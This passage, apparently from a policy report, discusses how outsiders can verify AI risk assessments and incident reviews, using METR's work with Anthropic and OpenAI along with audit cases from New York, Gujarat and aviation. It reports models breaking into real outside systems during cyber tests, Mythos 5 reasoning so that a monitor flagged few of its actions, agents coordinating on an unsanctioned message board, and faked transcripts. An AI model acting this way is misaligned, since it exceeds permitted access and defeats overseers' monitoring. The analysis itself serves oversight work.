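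This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. If faster AI research is itself dangerous, publishing instructions for it would add to the danger. But the conflict will keep coming back, because the best evidence about why research has sped up is nearly the same thing as advice on how to speed it up. Anthropic would also want to hide that evidence for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided any particular cut. A second reviewer who saw the same material in confidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

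Redaction hadn't been much of a problem in earlier reports. In 2025 METR thought that Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance, and in March 2026 it found that the redacted passages hadn't greatly affected its conclusions. Those reports were about whether a model would misbehave, which a company can discuss at length without revealing how it trains its models.

When a report is redacted, the reviewer has still seen the evidence. But midway through the November study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there isn't even a private judgement to trust on that question.

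Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to relying on reviewers like this. The science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is young, and companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on judgement nobody else can examine. Financial auditing partly supports this. PCAOB inspectors also keep most of their evidence confidential but, unlike METR, they have detailed published standards to judge it against.

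### New York City's hiring law

Anthropic chose to invite an outside reviewer, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 makes outside assessment mandatory, though of a much simpler kind. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

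The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The duty is procedural, and an official can check much of it online.

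For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers couldn't say how many of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It meant that outsiders couldn't settle even the first of the four levels, existence.

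Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be mostly fair, but the published audits are a poor guide to the tools employers use, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Publishing the result could invite a discrimination claim.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not have been violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

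The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two about these tools. Job applicants are badly placed to complain, because those who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to look for its audit. The auditors also tested the city's 311 helpline, and three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

The department only had to check whether documents existed and had the required parts, not whether the work was competent, and it still missed most of the apparent violations. If the law had required the same officials to judge whether each audit used suitable data, they would have had a harder job and no better means of doing it.

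### Developers who agreed to be reviewed

METR's reviews can't show how good AI risk assessments are in general, because the developers mostly volunteered. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot assessments. Four of these companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risks from AI agents working inside them. Companies that never invited METR in don't appear, and their assessments may well be worse, since a developer with a careless assessment has good reason not to show it to a reviewer who will publish its mistakes.

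Even for Anthropic, the record may be incomplete. Anthropic could have vetoed the March and October 2026 reviews. It didn't, and it published or allowed a good deal of embarrassing criticism, which counts in its favour. But readers can't rule out that a developer with a veto has blocked harsher reviews.

Companies that volunteer for review also behave differently from companies that a regulator forces to cooperate. Anthropic answered METR's questions, corrected a wrong answer and revised its reports. In August 2026, while compiling transcripts for METR, it also found some that its search for cybersecurity incidents had missed. These led it to a fourth case of a model getting into an outside system, which it disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR said in 2025 that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.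 METR found the missing survey answer and the mistaken reply about training because Anthropic shared enough information, and a hostile company could have shared less.

No one has measured how much METR itself misses. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating all five times. A good reviewer would have done the same if the risk really was low each time, but so would a reviewer who couldn't recognise a dangerous model.

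## How can anyone tell whether an AI incident review was thorough?

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt mostly with harm that might never happen, whereas an incident review starts from something that went wrong, so reviewers have logs to read and people to question. But someone has to find the incident first, and a model can do something harmful in a handful of test runs out of millions without anyone noticing.

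A sound review establishes five things:

1. The search for cases was complete, or the reviewers have estimated how many they missed.
2. The reviewers know what happened, from records that neither the model nor the company could have altered.
3. They know why it happened and why nobody stopped it, and they have tested that explanation.
4. The organisation changed something that addresses those causes.
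5. The change works on cases that the people who designed it hadn't seen.

Incident-reporting laws don't help with the first item, because a developer can't report an incident that it never found.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Within a day, Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents of unauthorised access, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the access.

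Those 141,006 runs were the ones in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. They did not include the transcripts that Anthropic came across in August, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent). Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

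| Step | What a verifier can conclude | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 141,006 runs | There were at least three incidents | Anything missing from the list or overlooked in it |
| The set found in August | The list was wrong, and so was the count | Whether other sets are missing |
| 481 million transcripts, first stage | Another missing set is much less likely | Incidents that left none of the chosen signs |
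| 9.2 million transcripts, second stage | The search can recognise the four known incidents | How often it overlooks others, and how many milder cases there were |

The January incident was not among the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, so reading those runs more carefully would not have found it. A verifier should therefore ask how the company chose which runs to review before asking how well it searched them. Network logs are a better starting point for that choice than staff members' beliefs about which tests had internet access, because the logs record actual connections.

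Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. Sampling the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much. If a verifier read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of missed incidents would be about one in 1,000, which is still 472,000 transcripts. A verifier would learn more by planting disguised copies of known incidents and counting how many the search finds.

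Claude, which read the transcripts, can also be misled by the reasoning in them. Anthropic tested one of its existing Claude-based monitors on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model had argued persuasively in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The large search did find this incident, but it could have missed others in which the model explained itself equally well.

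### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of incidents in a set of records if two teams search it independently.

Suppose two teams search Larkfield's logs. The first finds 8 incidents and the second finds 10, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 8, or 62.5 percent. If it finds the same share of all incidents, its 10 are 62.5 percent of the total:

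Estimated total = 8 × 10 / 5 = 16

The teams found 13 different incidents between them (8 + 10 − 5), so they probably missed about 3. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. Even if there were 30 incidents, searches that found 8 and 10 would share at least 5 about 6 percent of the time.

The estimate will be too low if the teams use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones. Suppose Larkfield really had 30 incidents, but in 14 of them the model's reasoning was so persuasive that neither tool could recognise the problem. Both teams are then effectively searching for the other 16, and 16 is roughly what the formula will give them. Even if no incident is invisible, shared strengths increase the overlap. With 7 incidents in common instead of 5, the estimate falls to about 11. (If the teams search different parts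 of the logs, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.)

Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the later, large one found four, including the same three. The formula's estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, with none missing, is unreliable because the searches weren't independent. Both relied on AI to read transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about the first three incidents when it ran the second search.

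A second search should use a different kind of evidence. AISI discovered its own incident that July because its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, before anyone had read the transcript.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it on, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real.

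By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its first explanation and much of the reassurance it had given. It admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it wrote. To test those claims, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1 percent of its steps.

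The researchers then edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and reran the model from that point. With this change, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose at one step from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. So a false belief can't be the whole explanation, although the model did abandon its original route when a message stated outright that the system was live.

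The newest model's decision to stop the attack may have been luck, because it usually continued when the researchers reran it from various points. A review of the original transcript alone would have missed this.

A good review also asks why the organisation let the incident happen. In July Anthropic said that checking every internet connection before the tests, or watching the logs live, could have exposed the problem sooner. It found no single root cause in the models' training, but it found a decision it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting that a task can't be done. It released the other, which employees found more usable and which did only slightly worse on tests of conduct. The admission is a good sign, because it is embarrassing and no outsider could have discovered it. Readers still can't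 tell from it whether Anthropic left out other decisions.

### Two accounts of Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident and covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It accepted part of the blame because it had no monitoring built to watch the test live and had been slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Faulty instructions also made the task look impossible in some runs, but the models sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

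On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's conduct. They agree on the basic facts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Both also found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models did much better. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the investigations had been separate, but Järviniemi and colleagues, who wrote AISI's analysis, worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings with it as they worked.

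According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that the newer models may have done better partly because of better alignment training, while AISI can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognised a test.

AISI's own results are consistent with either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack an outsider to complete a task. Mythos 5 carried the attack through to the final stage in 60 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

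Anthropic's best evidence for the training explanation comes from its September review. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Both versions came from the same half-trained model, which rules out many other differences between them. But the exercises may also have taught the model to recognise tests of conduct, and the comparison would settle the question only if both versions were equally likely to recognise one. The comparison also used only 12 scenarios.

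Both explanations could be partly right. If training made the difference, the newer models should also behave well where nothing suggests a test, but if they were only reacting to the test, they will do worse in real use. Neither organisation has the data to tell, so AISI seems right not to choose between them. Anthropic has more reason to prefer its own explanation, though it presents it only as a hypothesis.

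### Did the changes work?

Anthropic added live monitors that can block a model's actions, stricter requirements for outside partners and new tests before release. It tried the monitors on the incidents and reported that they reliably caught the behaviour. Any fix would be expected to pass that test, because the people who built it knew what it had to catch. The monitors' performance on the next unfamiliar incident will be much better evidence.

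Whether the new models look safer depends on which older model they are compared with and on which test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two new models did much better than Mythos 5, whose result was unusually bad, but no better than the older Opus 4.7, at 22 percent. In another test, which measured attempts to get out of a closed environment, Mythos 5.1 made none, while Opus 4.7 tried in 48 percent of runs.

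Opus 5's 31 percent is also much higher than the 1 percent that AISI found, but Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions and used different scenarios. As with release thresholds, a verifier should get the company to name its measure before it sees the results.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company on behalf of METR. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR worked without payment and that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. At that rate,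 a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts will probably see three or four fakes. Reviewers of incidents like this need logs stored where the agents can't change them.

The investigators were open about the terms of their work. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, adds that the investigators also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, brought in to validate its key findings.

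OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, but the activity that led to the breach began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An investigation limited to that week can explain how the agents behaved at the height of the attack, but it's a poor way to find out why nobody stopped them in the two months before.

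A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity, and that they relied on an AI model that had itself taken part in the bad behaviour to analyse the transcripts. Another reader replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information. Still, without the main model, the investigators couldn't rerun it from the moment before it misbehaved, which is how Anthropic found the biggest mistakes in its July account.

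METR got better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to systematically log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. If an outside reviewer searched the same records for incidents, the reviewer's findings and the company's log would provide the two lists that capture-recapture needs.

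### How air-accident investigators work

Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from assigning blame and from the airline involved. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads investigations. It is independent of the airlines and of the aviation regulator, whose rules may have contributed to the crash. Airlines and manufacturers provide experts, who know the aircraft best but have an interest in the result, so the board reaches its own conclusions. US law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to hide a mistake.

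Anthropic wrote in July that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", which is half of this approach. But it chose what to search, explained its own failure and tested its own fixes. AISI likewise investigated a test it had designed.

An investigator who is independent of the operator can more easily leave a case unsolved. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the NTSB closed its first investigation without finding the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. The board eventually traced that crash to a valve that could jam and push the rudder the wrong way, and in 2001 it revised its report on the first crash to give the same cause. An airline or manufacturer that wanted to close the matter in 1992 might have blamed bad weather.

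Airliner crashes are almost impossible to hide, so the NTSB rarely has to wonder whether it has missed one. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents and still can't be sure it found them all. But if the developer gives AI investigators the model, they can rerun it hundreds of times from the moment before it went wrong, which crash investigators can't do with a flight.

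## Who should do the checking, and does it matter who chooses and pays them?

The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash, but METR could study Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic allowed it to. Developers also usually choose their own evaluators, and pay any that accept money. The best evidence on whether such arrangements distort the results comes from a randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

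### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory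 look.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the system. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

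- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

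A 20 percent check is likely to catch a habitual cheat quickly. If an auditor invented one reading at each of ten plants, the chance that a college checked at least one of them would be 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10).

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, probably because such readings attracted less attention. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

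Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

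Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why the changes probably need one another. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the readings, because a plant can still offer a bribe. Checks are weaker if plants choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient still get work. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to cover the cost of taking measurements. Making plants change auditors isn't enough either, since the old system already limited how long an auditor could work for a plant to three years.

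The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it honestly, and a college with the same instruments could check their readings. An AI evaluator's judgement is much harder to check, so leniency is probably a bigger danger for AI, and the Gujarat remedy is harder to copy.

### Which factory auditors report fewer violations

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The auditors, who all worked for one large auditing company, reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the supplier before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

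The study was observational, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. It also counts only the violations that auditors reported, and the true number is unknown. A longer list doesn't always mean a better audit, because inexperienced inspectors sometimes report trivial faults that a veteran would ignore. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial.

The finding about returning auditors is hard to apply to AI. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they already know about and become friendly with the managers. But an AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer trains its models and where it keeps its records, and a rule requiring a new team every year would lose this knowledge. Replacing a third of the team each year might be a reasonable compromise.

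### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Evaluators who work inside a company like this are called embedded evaluators.

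EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

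These terms are better than the earlier ones, under which Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and cut anything non-public from METR's study of the company's research speed. The broader the categories are, the less the new limits help. An easy improvement would be to let a neutral person read the disputed passages and decide whether they belong in a category.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the evidence missing from METR's redacted study of the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White calls the loss of outside checking a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. METR, a private nonprofit, therefore knows more about this question than the elected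 committee does, because Anthropic chose to share the information with METR.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test that OpenAI used on o3, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Its largest evaluation partner is the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

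That money could train a lot of evaluators, but Accenture is also paid to help organisations adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model could hurt that business. A large firm can afford to lose one client and has a reputation to protect, but the same was true of Arthur Andersen, which still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

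### Is METR independent enough?

A month before Anthropic announced the October terms, Gyges argued that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on the company. Some of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a judgement may be too kind, but not by how much.

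Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. A fee from the developer would be worse, because METR uses the tokens for tests and research and they don't make anyone there richer. The tokens would matter most if METR couldn't work without them. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy at least some of its own. A law could also oblige developers to supply tokens to any qualified evaluator.

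The links through METR's donors are less direct. Gyges traces them to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the research centre that METR grew out of and a RAND Corporation programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

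METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. That seems right about recording everything, but a few people can still find serious faults. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. However, a few people can't show that a company of that size has no serious faults left.

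METR's lack of authority may be the most serious objection, though Gyges treats it as the least important. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can presumably ask it to leave. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but that protection is weakest when METR has found something even more embarrassing. METR's staff know this, and it could affect how they word a report even if no one at Anthropic pressures them.

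METR's record is the best reply. In May, METR told readers that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't support its conclusion, at a time when METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access. METR has also been modest about its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, explains that METR hadn't meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and calls its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. Cotra, who objected in a personal capacity to relying on judgement that outsiders can't examine, also works at METR.

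So METR and Gyges disagree less than the tone of the critique suggests. Much of Gyges' anger is about Amodei's comparison with the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, who have powers METR lacks.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has only some of the features that changed auditors' behaviour in Gujarat. Anthropic doesn't pay METR a fee, so METR has no income to lose by being strict. But Anthropic chose METR, no second team repeats a sample of its work, and METR gains only a better reputation if its judgement turns out to be accurate.

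### Who else could do it

There are at least three alternatives to an evaluator whom the developer invites:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited evaluator, such as METR at Anthropic | The developer | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers | The developer |
| Government examiner | The government | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government |
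| Private auditor with a public overseer | The developer | The developer | The developer, by changing auditors |
| Assigned evaluator | A regulator | The industry, through a central fund | The regulator |

US bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The banks can't dismiss these examiners, who can demand records. But these powers help only if the examiners use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious the bank's problems were, and hadn't acted quickly enough to make the bank fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

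Governments would also have to recruit people whom developers can pay far more. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable team, though it too depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access.

Private auditors under a public overseer could grow faster, because firms such as Accenture can hire at market rates. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend, and it resembles the American system for financial audits, in which PCAOB inspections have to compensate for companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had backed a stronger remedy, requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reforms didn't include it.

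The closest match to the Gujarat scheme would be for a regulator to assign evaluators. It would keep a list of qualified organisations, collect a fee from every developer, choose the evaluator for each assessment, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. Because the regulator would make the choice, evaluators could not win business by being lenient. Developers would need a right to object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor, but the regulator would still pick the replacement.

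To base pay on accuracy, the regulator would need an equivalent of the colleges' readings. Planted flaws might work, with part of the evaluator's fee depending on how many it found. The danger is that evaluators would learn to look for the kinds of flaws regulators tend to plant.

Assignment also requires a long enough list of assessors. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms. If only five organisations can assess an advanced model, and two have recent ties to the developer, the regulator has three to choose from. Each would do a third of the developer's assessments on average, and could easily guess that it would be back.

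Of the four arrangements, assignment has the most direct evidence behind it, but a regulator couldn't rely on it for the hardest work until more organisations can do that work. In the meantime, a law could give invited evaluators some of the protection they lack, for example by requiring a developer to get the regulator's consent before ending their access.

### Finding people who are both expert and independent

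Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers find their own external evaluators, and the AI Office has to decide whether they are good enough. The Office is working on a system for scoring them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, know how to assess systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change as the field develops.

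METR would be a difficult case for such a system. Its team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, and any embedded evaluator is likely to depend on the developer in this way. If "operational influence" includes this dependence, the rule would exclude the evaluators with the best access. Otherwise, the rule needs another test, such as whether the evaluator could finish its work after the developer withdrew its help. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI, so the Office could end up scoring its own contractor.

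These problems are hard to avoid in a field this small. An evaluator has to know, for instance, how a model can pretend during training to share its developer's aims. Most people who know this learned it at a developer or at one of a few nonprofits, and many of them share friends, former employers and donors. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the best evaluators.

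Suppose Larkfield's assessment has ten serious flaws. An expert who used to work there finds eight but reports only six, playing down the other two out of loyalty to old colleagues. An accountant with no ties to Larkfield finds three and reports all three. The expert's report is more useful because it reveals twice as many flaws, unless the two played down are the worst. Independence also achieves little if the checker doesn't examine the assessment properly, as QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case showed.

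A regulator could use both. The expert would do the assessment, and people with no ties to Larkfield would then question the expert, check that every flaw in the working notes appears in the report, and repeat a few tests. Gujarat divided the work in a similar way. The colleges that checked the readings knew how to measure pollution but never audited those plants, so the plants were not their customers. For AI, the second team could come from universities, security companies or another country's government institute.

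The second team will find this easier if the tests are repeatable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers guard closely. With a written method and secure access to the weights, a competent outsider could check some of an insider's results without trusting the insider. This would work for test scores, but less well for judgements such as whether a threat model leaves out the worst risk. For those, a regulator would still need a second expert with different ties.

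## What does quality review cost, and can sampling or AI reviewers make it affordable?

Having a second team repeat the first team's tests makes a review more reliable but also more expensive. Reviewers of AI risk assessments rarely publish their costs. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is the best starting point because METR disclosed how much staff time it used.

### What a thorough review takes

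Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That is about 28 person-weeks, or 0.6 of a working year. Assuming a full-time researcher costs $400,000 a year, including management and office space, the staff cost was about $240,000. This leaves out the free tokens, the time of the roughly 15 people METR interviewed, and the years METR had already spent learning to do this work. Doubling the total to allow for these gives about $500,000.

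For that money, METR answered essentially one question, how fast AI was speeding up research, though it also used the access to review a section of Anthropic's risk report. Permanent access costs more. If all six METR employees described by EconoTimes worked at Anthropic full time, they would cost about $2.4 million a year at the same rate. This roughly agrees with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million a year for their top two levels of assurance.

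Other reviews take much less work. Jurkovic and two colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal risk report. Reading a report as long as the 186-page August one would take each person about two and a half days at ten pages an hour, plus time to think and write. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half the time the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate in most cases. It ran five tasks and said it wasn't trying to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

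A short review can still find something important. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a review of OpenAI's model that took under three weeks. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and finished on 13 November, four days before the release. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the flaw mattered mainly if somebody got past the filters. SecureBio could work this quickly because it had specialists, a ready-made test and versions of the model without filters. Judging whether a company has correctly explained its own progress takes longer, because reviewers have to get the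 evidence from the company's records and employees.

Now imagine that a regulator wanted a review the size of METR's for each of 12 developers in each of four areas: biology, cyberattacks, misalignment and automated research. That makes 48 reviews, or about 29 person-years, at a cost of around $12 million a year. Even if the real figure were three times as high, governments could afford it:

- The UK's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff.
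- The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other things, such as policy and support for European AI companies.
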